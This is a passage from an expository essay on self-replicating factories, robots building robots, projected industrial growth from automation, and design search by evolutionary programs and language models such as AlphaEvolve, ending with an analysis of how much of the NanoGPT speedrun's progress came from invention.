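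The NASA study, which ran for about ten weeks in the summer of 1980, analysed closure for a factory on the Moon. Its designers proposed to land a 100-tonne "seed". Robots would melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs and dig up more soil around the edge. A chemical plant would extract useful elements from that soil, and other sections would make parts and assemble them, all under a roof of solar cells. Mobile robots would do the repairs. The seed was to make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, which it could use either to double in size or to build a second factory elsewhere. Freitas and Zachary chose the one-year figure as a trial value and described their numbers for the components as crude. They also estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card.

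Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into three kinds. The factory has matter closure if it can produce every part of itself, energy closure if it can power the work, and information closure if it can control the work. A factory can have one kind without the others. If people on Earth steered all the robots by remote control, the factory might make every bolt and solar cell on site and still be unable to reproduce without those people. To reproduce, the factory must also make enough of each part, and make them fast enough.

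If the factory can't make ball bearings, the designers can add a machine that makes them, but that machine may contain other parts that the factory can't make, which call for further machines. If every 100 parts added to the list of those the factory must make require 50 new ones on average, a list of 100 grows to 150, then 175, and never passes 200. If every 100 require 100 or more, the list grows forever and full closure is impossible. Freitas and Gilbreath found no reason in principle why the list couldn't stop growing, because Earth's industry as a whole, with its human workers, makes all of its own machines. But nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

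Most designers have aimed for less than full closure. Studies of manufacturing in space from around that time thought that 90–96% was attainable, though for factories that didn't have to copy themselves. Engineers call the rest *vitamin parts*, since a machine needs only small amounts of them but can't do without them. The usual measure is mass. Suppose that a lunar factory makes 95% of the mass of its machines on site and imports 5%. Each imported tonne then supports 1/0.05 = 20 tonnes of machines. In general, if *s* is the share that the factory makes itself, then

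tonnes of machines per imported tonne = 1 / (1 − *s*).

At 90% closure, each imported tonne is enough to build 10 tonnes of machines, and at 99% it is enough to build 100. Most of the gain comes from the last few per cent, as it does with the share of faults that robots can repair.

Partial closure also limits the factory's growth to what its suppliers can deliver. A 100-tonne factory that doubles every year at 95% closure needs 5 tonnes of vitamin parts in the first year, 10 in the second and 2,560 in the tenth. If Earth can send only 5 tonnes a year, the factory can add at most 100 tonnes of machines a year, however many robots it has, so its growth is no longer exponential.

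The last few percent of a factory's materials are hard to supply because they include the rarest ingredients. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery. A factory built from the 84 elements that American industry uses would need nearly 3,000 kilograms for full closure, whereas one designed around 18 elements would need 45. Either factory could reach 90% closure with 2 to 14 kilograms. They concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5–10%, and that anyone who wanted complete independence should design the machines to suit the local soil.

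Measuring a factory's independence by mass can also overstate it. Freitas and Gilbreath's examples of vitamin parts, which have to be brought in from outside, are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, all light and hard to make. Chips are the most difficult. They are a tiny part of a robot's weight, but the robot doesn't work without them, and making them takes extremely pure silicon, a very clean factory, and production machines that also contain chips. The lunar design included a section for electronics, but it was never built.

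Gears are a more immediate limit for humanoid robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that high-precision reducers restrict production, while most other components don't. Reducers are compact gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Their supply currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output, though Epoch expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

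### Robots in robot factories

A factory on Earth can buy the parts it can't make, so closure matters less there than how much of the work robots do. In September 1980 the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka where industrial robots would make other robots with almost no human intervention. According to Freitas and Zachary, it was supposed to produce $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in its first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million within five years with 200, less than a tenth of the usual workforce. They expected a feedback loop in which robots built by robots would be cheaper, more firms would buy them, and the sales would pay for more automation. Japan's government had also supported a study of a factory where ten people would do the work of about 750.

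These were plans, but Freitas and Zachary describe a computer-controlled system already at work at the Ingersoll-Rand Company, where it mostly made parts for hoists and winches. It needed three operators and a supervisor on each 12-hour shift, and they cite a calculation that producing the same output manually would take about 30 operators. That is a reduction of seven or eight to one, compared with 75 to one in the Japanese study. The system also only machined parts, which is easier to automate than assembling them.

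Humanoid makers have revived the idea. In 2025 two American companies, Figure and Apptronik, announced that they planned to use their robots to build more of the same robots, in Apptronik's case with the contract manufacturer Jabil. UBTech, whose Walker S2 swaps its own battery, said in January 2026 that its latest robots were at most half as efficient as human workers, according to MERICS. It hopes to reach 80% of human efficiency by 2027, and to increase production from 500 robots in 2025 to 10,000 a year.

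Robots half as efficient as people could still replicate, since a robot working two shifts would do as much as a person does in one. The range of tasks is a harder problem. MERICS lists dexterity, motion control and hands that can do several jobs among the things UBTech still has to improve, and assembling a robot requires all three.

In January 2026 Siemens and the British company Humanoid tested a wheeled robot with a human-like upper body at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. It took containers from stacks and carried them to a conveyor belt, where workers collected them. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) reports the companies' figures of 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours, with a success rate above 90%. At 90%, six moves an hour would fail. The test is useful evidence because it took place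 on a live production site, but the robot only brought containers to the people who do the manufacturing.

Texas Instruments, an American chip maker, has bought UBTech's Walker S2 robots for its semiconductor plants, and UBTech uses Texas Instruments components in its robots. MERICS calls this a potential reciprocal supply chain. If the robots learned to do a substantial part of the work in those plants, they would be helping to make one of their own vitamin parts, the components that a self-copying machine has to get from outside. For now, the arrangement mainly suggests where robots might start helping to make such parts.

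Overall production figures don't yet show machines multiplying by themselves. Epoch finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, with wide variation between types, and that it can't rise much above the current trend until new factories open. At the average pace, humanoid production would take about fifteen years to grow thirtyfold and reach the limit set by today's supply of reducers. If production doubled every year, this would take five years.

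### The industrial explosion

The argument for much faster growth is that robots could remove a limit on today's economy. A company that builds a second factory also has to find people to staff it, and it can't manufacture them. If robots could do all the physical work, including mining, construction and chip making, they could build the second factory's workforce as well as the factory. If each complete set of automated industries could build another in a year, one set would become two after one year, four after two and 1,024 after ten, all built to the original design with no further inventions needed.

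In *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) expect such growth to come in three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar argue that, with current physical technology and fully automated mental work, the robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost any structure that physics allows. This would require a great deal of invention, so only the middle stage tests what copying alone can do.

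Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, tries to calculate the rate from economic data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder uses the American government's *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium, for example, might include the electricity, ore and machining that smelters use. Other tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. Binder replaces human labour with robots and computer chips, then calculates how fast the whole set of industries could grow if it put its output back into making more of itself. The method for finding that maximum rate also comes from von Neumann. The calculation allows for machines wearing out, because the tables include what industries spend on replacing them.

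With 402 industries and the production methods of 2017, Binder finds that physical output could double roughly every year. Data from other rich countries give similar results. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, one of a series of longer posts, Binder lets the production methods change, for example by building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner or by using whichever method from the past was cheapest. The doubling times vary with the assumptions:

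| Assumption | Doubling time of physical output |
|---|---|
| Methods of 2017 | about 1 year |
| With delays for construction | well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's production costs | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Production methods allowed to change | 4 to 8 months |

These growth rates are much higher than today's mainly because today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Robots and chips are a small fraction of output in the calculation, so growth would hardly slow even if they cost ten times as much. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who earns $30 an hour. Leaving out power and repairs, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At half a person's efficiency, the figure UBTech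 reports, it would take twelve weeks. Investors would still find robots attractive if they were much more expensive or less efficient than this, as long as they could do the job at all.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* points out that the United States couldn't switch immediately to maximum growth, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and raw metal. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

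How much this calculation proves depends on its first assumption, that AI can do all the mental work people do and can therefore also control robots. Binder argues that hardware isn't the obstacle, because people have for decades used remote-controlled machines for skilled work, including surgery and handling radioactive material. That is good evidence about arms and grippers but weaker evidence about cost and reliability, since people used such machines mostly where nobody could go in person. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. That seems right, because input-output tables can show how fast an automated economy could grow but not whether anyone will be able to automate it.

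Most economists expect far less from AI. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* says they foresee a few percentage points of growth at best, and cites a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu. Binder objects that they usually reject the premise instead of asking what would follow from it, and that one widely cited estimate, about 1% of American output over a decade, in effect holds AI at its 2023 abilities. The two sides are answering different questions, so an economist can accept Binder's arithmetic and still expect 1% if she thinks robots will need people for a long time.

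Raw materials are another difficulty. One commenter on the series calculated that extracting today's quantities of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, although people would use less as prices rose. In response to the general worry about materials, Binder argues that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. He expects cheap oil to run out but thinks an economy could run on electricity instead. But the overall figure for mining may hide the problem, because gold matters in electronics and a shortage of one vitamin part can hold up a machine even when everything else is plentiful.

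Laws could also prevent people from building such an economy. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer and better armed than its neighbours. He thinks slow adoption would delay the economy by only a few years. Both are predictions about governments and firms, and the production tables are not evidence for them.

A few tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone doing the other nineteen could move to that one. The calculation is the same as for vitamin parts, except that the import is human labour. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach this limit in a little over four years. Binder thinks we will probably know how to automate the remaining tasks by then, but that would require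 new designs, and copying existing machines doesn't produce them.

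## Improving a machine within limits that people have set

Copying the warehouse robot also copies its weak elbow. A machine can find a better elbow without understanding elbows at all, as long as people have told it what it may alter and how to measure the result. Engineers call this *search*, or optimisation. People fix the goal, a test that turns the goal into a score, and the *design space*, which is the set of variants that the search may consider. The machine then repeats a short loop:

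1. Start with one or more designs from the design space.
2. Make variants, usually by changing the designs with the best scores so far.
3. Test every variant and record its score.
4. Keep the best designs and discard the rest.
5. Go back to step 2, or stop if the time or money has run out and report the best design.

For the warehouse robot's elbow, engineers might allow 20 thicknesses, 5 lubricants and 10 top speeds. That makes 1,000 combinations, few enough for a program to try them all in a simulation. Ten features with ten settings each would make ten billion, so the program could test only some of them. The loop needs fewer tests because it relies on good designs resembling each other. If they don't, the search can get stuck at a *local optimum*, a design that is better than its near neighbours but worse than something quite different.

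Many searches use methods based on biology. A *mutation* changes one design at random, and a *crossover* combines parts of two. A design's score is called its *fitness*. Step 4 adds the selection that von Neumann's self-copying machine lacked.

### The mother robot

*Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes a robot that carries out most of this loop with real objects. This "mother robot" is an industrial arm with a gripper and hot glue. It builds small crawling robots from one to five cubes each. The cubes are either 6 centimetres wide, with a battery and a motor that turns one face, or smaller and made of plain wood. At most three cubes in a crawler have motors, because anything over 550 grams slips out of the gripper.

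Every crawler has a "genome", a list of building instructions with one entry per cube. Each entry specifies how the arm should turn the half-built robot, which kind of cube to pick up and where to glue it. It also sets how far the motor swings and where in its cycle the motor starts. The arm follows the list and carries the finished crawler to a test area. A Bluetooth signal then starts the motors. An overhead camera records how far the crawler moves in four or eight seconds, and its average speed is its fitness.

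Each generation had ten crawlers. The fastest passed to the next generation unchanged, and a program created the rest by mutation and crossover, choosing faster crawlers more often as parents. The researchers ran five experiments of ten generations each, testing 500 candidates in total. About 96% of construction attempts succeeded, and a crawler that the arm failed to build scored zero.

| Experiment | Best three in first generation (cm/s) | Best three in last generation (cm/s) | Gain |
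|---|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | 1.6 | 2.9 | 81% |
| Carpet | 1.3 | 2.9 | 123% |
| Carpet, motor settings fixed | 3.1 | 6.2 | 100% |
| Soft foam | 2.8 | 6.7 | 139% |
| Soft foam, fewer building rules | 5.0 | 7.2 | 44% |

In the third experiment, the motor settings couldn't change, so the doubling in speed came from putting the cubes together differently. The measurements were noisy, and an unchanged crawler could score quite differently the next time. The best three of any ten crawlers will probably include some lucky ones, but that applies to the first generation as much as to the last, so luck doesn't easily explain gains of this size in all five experiments. The first two experiments seem to have ended at a local optimum, with very simple crawlers that reached only 2.9 cm/s.

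Iida wrote in a popular article that the mother robot manufactures its children "without human intervention". That is true of most of the construction, but people took every crawler apart by hand and cleaned off the glue. In the last experiment, someone also disabled motors that might have hit another cube and held up crawlers that would have fallen over during assembly.

People had also chosen the two kinds of cube, the glue, the possible motor settings, the maximum size, the test floor and the odds of each kind of mutation in advance. They had decided to reward speed, so a crawler that could climb a step or carry a load would not have scored any higher for it. Iida says that the mother robot can "invent" designs, but whether it does depends on what counts as a new design. He also says that its children are too simple to become mothers themselves. The mother robot did not get better at building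 or designing between the first generation and the last.

The building rules also influenced the results. In the first four experiments, the program rejected any crawler that would topple over at some stage of assembly. When the researchers dropped this rule in the fifth, the variety of shapes rose, and the search was still finding successful new ones in the last generation. The researchers credit the relaxed rule, which probably did help, but they also began that experiment with crawlers that had done well before and made large mutations more common, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

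In *The trade-off between morphology and control in the co-optimized design of robots*, a later study with the same type of arm, each child had just two simple cubes, but there were almost infinitely many ways to join them. The researchers therefore had to restrict the positions and motor settings to a finite list.

### From simulation to working robots

Building every candidate design limits how many a search can test, so most researchers test designs in simulation and build only the best ones. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes how Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that fought over a cube, but these existed only in a computer. Lipson and Pollack (2000) later built some of the designs they evolved, as reported in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*.

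Lipson and Pollack started their search with 200 simulated robots that had no parts. A program added, changed and removed bars, motors that lengthened or shortened the bars, and artificial neurons that controlled the motors. Fitness was the distance a robot moved in simulation. It usually took several tens of generations for any robot to move, because it first needed a working controller connected to a motor. After 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 tests, Lipson and Pollack picked three successful robots. A 3D printer made each body in one piece, joints included, and people only had to snap in the motors.

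All three robots moved in the way the simulation had predicted, but two of them didn't get nearly as far:

| Robot | Distance in simulation (cm) | Distance when built, adjusted for size (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 |

The limbs of the arrow and the pusher slipped on the floor because the simulation had treated friction unrealistically. As a result, the robot with the lowest simulated score of the three travelled the farthest in reality. If Lipson and Pollack had built only the top scorer, it would have covered about 60% of the distance that the lowest scorer could cover.

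Roboticists call this difference between simulated and real behaviour the *reality gap*. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) explains that it can come from the physics of movement, the sensors, the motors or the design of the system, and that soft materials and contact between objects are still hard to simulate. In *Computational Design and Fabrication of Modular Robots with Untethered Control* (2025), a program optimised frog-like robots for different terrains, but the researchers adjusted the robots' gaits by hand after building them. Another of their robots was meant to change into a dome or a saddle, but its own weight stopped it from fully changing shape.

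One remedy is to vary the simulated conditions at random, so that a controller learns to handle a range of floors, loads and faulty readings that probably includes the real ones. *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) uses this method to train one controller for a wide range of four-legged bodies. A second program then searches for the body that uses energy most efficiently on a given task. For this search, the researchers gave every body the same disturbances instead of random ones, because a mediocre body could otherwise have scored best by being tested on an easier floor.

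The most impressive results from physical machines so far are in *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team evolved robot hands without assuming a palm or a particular number of fingers. Each design could have up to five chains of segments and 25 joints, and a program trained a separate controller for each one in simulation. The best design for turning objects had two working fingers and a short stump that did nothing. It turned objects at 3.66 radians per second (about 35 turns a minute) in simulation, but the printed hand reached only 1.39 radians per second, 38% of the simulated speed.

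The real hand lost most of its simulated speed, but it was still almost twice as fast as the best earlier optimised design, which had turned objects at 0.74 radians per second. That advantage is what matters when choosing between designs. A hand that evolved to pick things up succeeded 99% of the time in simulation and about 80% of the time in reality, while one that pulled a cube out of a pipe worked equally well in both. Another evolved hand turned cubes even faster than the first turning hand but failed with every other test object.

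### Robot design with language models

Mutations are random, and the larger a design is, the more likely they are to break the building rules. When the mother robot's program mutated crawlers with one cube, about 19% of the results broke the rules, compared with 55% for crawlers with three cubes. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about machines, so it might propose changes that are more likely to work.

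Language models could also judge candidate designs. In *Large Language Models as Natural Selector for Embodied Soft Robot Design*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on soft robots, giving the models a description of the task and the body. The models showed promise but struggled when designs performed similarly. This is a problem for a search, because after a few rounds the remaining candidates are all fairly good and differ only slightly.

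Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Becomes Memory*, use a language model to propose designs and a simulator to test them. Their program also writes down lessons from the results, such as which structures worked and which to avoid, along with the designs that support each lesson. Evolutionary search normally keeps information from earlier trials only in the surviving designs, so the written lessons are a real addition. The program drew its lessons from small robots and applied them to a larger design space, where on average it matched or beat an ordinary evolutionary search on all seven tasks, though the tasks were all simulated.

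In *Bridging Language and Physics*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went on to build robots. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to design flexible robots that bend when motors pull on tendons, much as fingers do. When GPT-5 wrote a complete design in one attempt, almost none of its designs worked even as simulation files. The researchers then divided the work among several agents, with one proposing concepts and another writing the file. A simulator checked whether the robot collapsed, hit itself or failed to move, and the agents used the error reports to try again, up to eight times.

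This system produced 15 designs for each of 14 tasks, at an average cost of 73 cents and in under nine minutes per design. In simulation, 96.2% were physically valid, but only 26.7% could do their task after training. Success rates ranged from over three-quarters for pushing a button down to one in fifteen for opening drawers and zero for brushing a wall with controlled force. The low rates are partly due to the loop, because its feedback mostly concerned whether a design was physically sound, and it had no good way to give the designer feedback on how well the robot did its task.

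The researchers 3D-printed three successful designs for catching and grasping, and the printed versions did the same tasks in reality. This shows that a language model can design a simple working robot, although the researchers compared the results with simulation only visually and gave no figures like those for the evolved hands. Some other designs that scored highly in simulation couldn't be built.

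### AlphaEvolve

Searches for better computer programs mostly avoid the reality gap, because a computer can run the actual program rather than a simulation of it. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs by using language models to write variants.

The user supplies a working program, which may be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluator, a second program that runs each candidate and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve chooses an earlier candidate as the parent, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model then writes new lines of code to replace particular old ones. AlphaEvolve swaps them in, runs the evaluator and stores promising candidates for later rounds. To save time, it can give each candidate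 a few easy tests first and run the slower ones only on candidates that pass.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one to make many suggestions and a stronger one to make occasional, better ones. An earlier system, FunSearch, used small language models to evolve functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions, while AlphaEvolve could change hundreds of lines and needed only thousands. AlphaEvolve also worked better with better language models, so the 2025 results probably understate what the method can do with current ones.

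AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using fewer multiplications of single numbers. The usual method takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 matrices, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years.

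AlphaEvolve found the 48 steps indirectly, by improving a program that searched for such methods. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that this took 15 successive changes. The saving is only about 2%, but the result is unusually reliable because anybody can check the algebra. AlphaEvolve also improved the best known methods for other sizes of matrix, 14 in all. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

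Google has used other AlphaEvolve results in its own business. One is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity and had been in use for over a year by May 2025. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip. It made one *kernel*, a small piece of code that runs constantly during training, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it sped up the training of its own language model. The saving was small, though, and it doesn't show whether AlphaEvolve became better at making improvements.

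Other researchers have since used AlphaEvolve to prove new results about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of places), according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to a method for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Anant Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, announced in July 2026 that AlphaEvolve was generally available to the company's cloud customers.

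The method also works without Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems.

### Why the score matters so much

Candidates have to be quick to score, because the loop scores hundreds or thousands of them. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing per candidate, but that it can't handle tasks that need experiments by hand. If an elbow takes a year to wear out, testing 500 of them on ten rigs would take fifty years, and 500 is the number of candidates the mother robot tested. Engineers can speed up the wear by running the joint hot and overloaded, but then the program finds the elbow that best survives heat and overloading, which may not be the one that lasts longest in a warehouse.

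The score must also be reliable, and the more candidates a program tests, the more reliable it has to be. Suppose 100 crawlers all have a true speed of 5 cm/s and the measurements are typically off by about 1 cm/s. The highest score will be about 7.5 cm/s, so the search will appear to have found a 50% improvement when there is none. The usual solution is to test the winner again, and the mother robot retested its fastest crawlers in each new generation.

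Retesting doesn't help if the test makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a simulator greatly overrates one design in 10,000. An engineer who draws ten designs will almost certainly not draw an overrated one. A search through 100,000 designs will include about ten, and since it keeps the highest scores, its top result will probably be one of them.

Some designs for the flexible robots relied on impossibilities that the simulator allowed, such as a tendon running in a straight line through other parts of the body, or a small motor more powerful than almost any real one. Brodbeck and colleagues expected similar problems with their crawlers, so their program checked every new genome and rejected those that broke the building rules. Software can have the same problem, as when the repair programs stopped a crash but damaged the picture.

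Sometimes the test is accurate but measures the wrong thing. If the engineers score the elbow by how many hours it lasts, the program will choose the lowest top speed, and the robot will last for years while lifting very few boxes. The engineers could instead score the elbow by how many boxes it lifts before it fails. The program might then choose a joint so thick and heavy that it wears out the shoulder, and the engineers would have to add shoulder wear to the score. They may discover each omission only after the program has found a design that scores well because of it.

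AlphaEvolve's best results come from areas where this problem is small. A count of multiplications is hard to dispute once somebody has checked the algebra, and the new chip circuit had to pass tests showing that it still did the same calculation.

### Ceilings

Even a perfect score can't raise the limit on what a component is able to contribute. The faster kernel is a good example. If it does 1.23 times as much work per hour, it needs 1/1.23 = 81% of the time it needed before, a saving of 19%. This cut the whole training run by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the run. If *p* is the share of the total time that a component uses and *s* is how many times faster it becomes, then

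share of total time saved = *p* × (1 − 1/*s*).

With *p* at 5%, the saving can never exceed 5%, even if the kernel takes no time at all.

The hardware sets a second limit. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, and if a kernel already runs at 50% of that maximum, a better version can at most double its speed. If the kernel takes 5% of the training time, doubling its speed would save 2.5% of that time. Early gains are therefore a poor guide to later ones. A program that makes badly written code ten times faster in its first week may speed it up by only a few per cent more in the next year, because little is left to gain.

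People can often get past such a ceiling by changing what the search may alter. Strassen's method, for example, can help a kernel that already runs at full speed finish sooner by reducing the number of calculations. Engineers could also redesign the chip or drop the step that the kernel performs. Each of these options has a different ceiling.

### Does a wide enough space remove the limits?

The limits can be narrow, such as a list of lubricants to choose from, or so wide that they hardly restrict anything. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve can work on any problem whose solution can be written as an algorithm and checked automatically. The set of all programs contains every algorithm that anyone will ever write, including those for training better AI models. Lipson and Pollack imagined an equivalent search for hardware, with single atoms as building blocks and the laws of physics as the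 only rules.

The two-fingered hand and the 48-multiplication method are good evidence that search can do more than adjust what people have already designed. People had defined the spaces containing both, but nobody had found the hand or the method.

But a search may have no realistic chance of reaching some of the designs in its space. Lipson and Pollack note that earlier researchers who used larger building blocks and stricter rules got acceptable results sooner but excluded other designs. Guo and colleagues compared several ways of encoding designs and found that the choice of encoding can decide the outcome. With one common type, the search quickly got stuck because the encoding often failed to reproduce the right number of fingers and joints. In practice, a search is limited to the variants it is likely to try. A better language model widens that range without anyone changing the official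 design space, which is one reason to expect more from these systems as the models improve.

People still set the goal and the test when a machine has a wider space to search. Their work can even become harder, because a freer search has more ways to get a high score without doing what they wanted. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and the rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. Someone who asks for a faster kernel will at best get a faster kernel, even if training the model differently would have made that kernel unnecessary.

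## Inventing a new design

A search over thicknesses, lubricants and top speeds will never produce an arm without an elbow, because every design it can try has one. Somebody has to think of the elbowless arm first, and people usually call that step invention. But a wide enough search space would have contained the elbowless arm from the start, so whether a design counts as an invention depends on how much it differs from existing designs as well as on whether the search could have reached it.

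### Two ways to classify new designs

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, ask two questions about a new product. Do its components rely on the same basic ideas as before? And do they fit together in the same way? The answers give four kinds of innovation, shown here with the warehouse robot's arm:

| Kind | Ideas behind the components | Connections between them | Example |
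|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | same | same | a harder bearing in the elbow |
| Modular | new | same | an artificial muscle that bolts on where the elbow motor used to be |
| Architectural | same | new | the old motor, moved to the shoulder, pulls the forearm with a cable |
| Radical | new | new | a soft arm that bends along its whole length under air pressure |

Henderson and Clark were most interested in architectural innovation, because experienced engineers tend to overlook it. They studied the makers of machines that print circuit patterns on chips. One of these makers, Canon, brought out a machine that connected familiar components in a different way. Engineers at its competitor Kasper examined it and concluded that it was a copy of their own machine.

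A search program can also miss such a design because the old arm is a local optimum. The arm improves only if the program moves the motor to the shoulder and adds a cable in the same step. If it only moves the motor, the forearm can't move, and if it only adds the cable, the arm just gets heavier.

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), describes three kinds of thinking that lead to new ideas. *Combining* means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when an engineer who knows how bicycle brakes work runs a cable down a robot's arm. *Exploring* means looking for something nobody has tried within the accepted rules. If the rule is that an arm consists of stiff links and joints, the engineer might try three small elbows instead of one. *Transforming* means changing a rule to allow ideas that weren't possible before. If the engineer drops the rule that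 links must be stiff, she can think of a soft arm.

These classifications don't match. The soft arm is a radical innovation no matter who designs it, but a designer who thought of it by picturing an elephant's trunk has only combined two familiar things. A machine that could only combine familiar things might therefore still produce radical designs, and a language model has very many to combine because it has learned from descriptions of them. Boden also distinguishes ideas new to the thinker from ideas new to the world. A program that thought of a trunk-like arm today would be creative only in the first, weaker sense, since engineers have built such arms for decades.

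### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace doubted that machines could be creative. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She thought it might one day compose music, but wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", because it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On this view, the engineers who wrote the search program deserve the credit for a longer-lasting elbow.

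Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He argued that she had described the machine she knew and had no reason to expect originality from it, but that this doesn't show that every machine must lack it. He also asked how anyone could be sure that their own original work hadn't simply grown from what they had been taught. He then considered a weaker version of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us. He wrote that machines often surprised him, and that people think they can't because they assume that anyone who knows a set of rules immediately knows everything that follows from them.

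Surprise is weak evidence of invention, though, because the programs that stopped a crash and spoiled the colours of a picture surprised people too. Turing gives a better answer to Lovelace's objection later in the paper, where he proposes machines that learn and remarks that their teacher will often know very little about what goes on inside them. That describes today's AI models well. Nobody chose the numbers in a language model one by one, and its engineers often couldn't have told it how to do what it does. But people still decide what the machine should aim for, so that part of Lovelace's objection still holds.

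### How much invention progress needs

If most progress came from inventions, a machine that couldn't invent would soon run out of improvements to make. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a rare chance to measure how much progress does come from inventions. Contestants compete to train a small language model, with 124 million numbers, in the least time. Training ends when the model's average error on unfamiliar text falls to a fixed level. Everyone uses the same eight chips, and the code is public, so each contestant can start from the previous record. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

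In April 2026 METR published a study that graded every record, with help from an AI model, on how obvious the idea was and where it came from. A *shallow* change might be an upgrade to a newer software library. A *moderate* change takes expertise, such as a three-step increase in the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. A *deep* change is a novel idea, or an unobvious use of an idea from another field. A *breakthrough* is a research contribution that others adopt widely. The only obvious breakthrough is Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's numbers during training, which the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used. For origin, METR recorded whether contestants had *imported* the idea unchanged, *adapted* it substantially, or *invented* it for the contest.

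According to METR, shallow and moderate changes together accounted for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speed-up. Successive speed-ups multiply, since a program that becomes twice as fast and then three times as fast is six times as fast. The deep and breakthrough ideas therefore contributed a factor of about 31/21, or 1.5, not 10. METR's figures for the origin of the ideas also multiply. Imported ideas gave a factor of 6.7, adapted ones 3.0 and invented ones 1.6. Their product is about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding, while their sum is only 11.3.

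To divide a multiplied total fairly, we can count doublings. A 31-fold speed-up is almost five doublings, and a 21-fold one is about 4.4. If *f* is the factor from one group of changes and *S* is the total speed-up, then

share of the speed-up = log *f* / log *S*.

| Group of changes | Factor | Share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow and moderate | 21 | 89% |
| Deep and breakthrough | 1.5 | 11% |
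| Imported | 6.7 | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0 | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6 | 14% |

So nearly nine-tenths of the progress came from changes that a competent engineer could have made without a deep new idea. If those changes had worked equally well on their own, they would still have cut the record from 45 minutes to a little over two. This fits Jack Clark's opinion that AI progress is mostly engineering. It also means that machines could speed up AI research a good deal without inventing anything.

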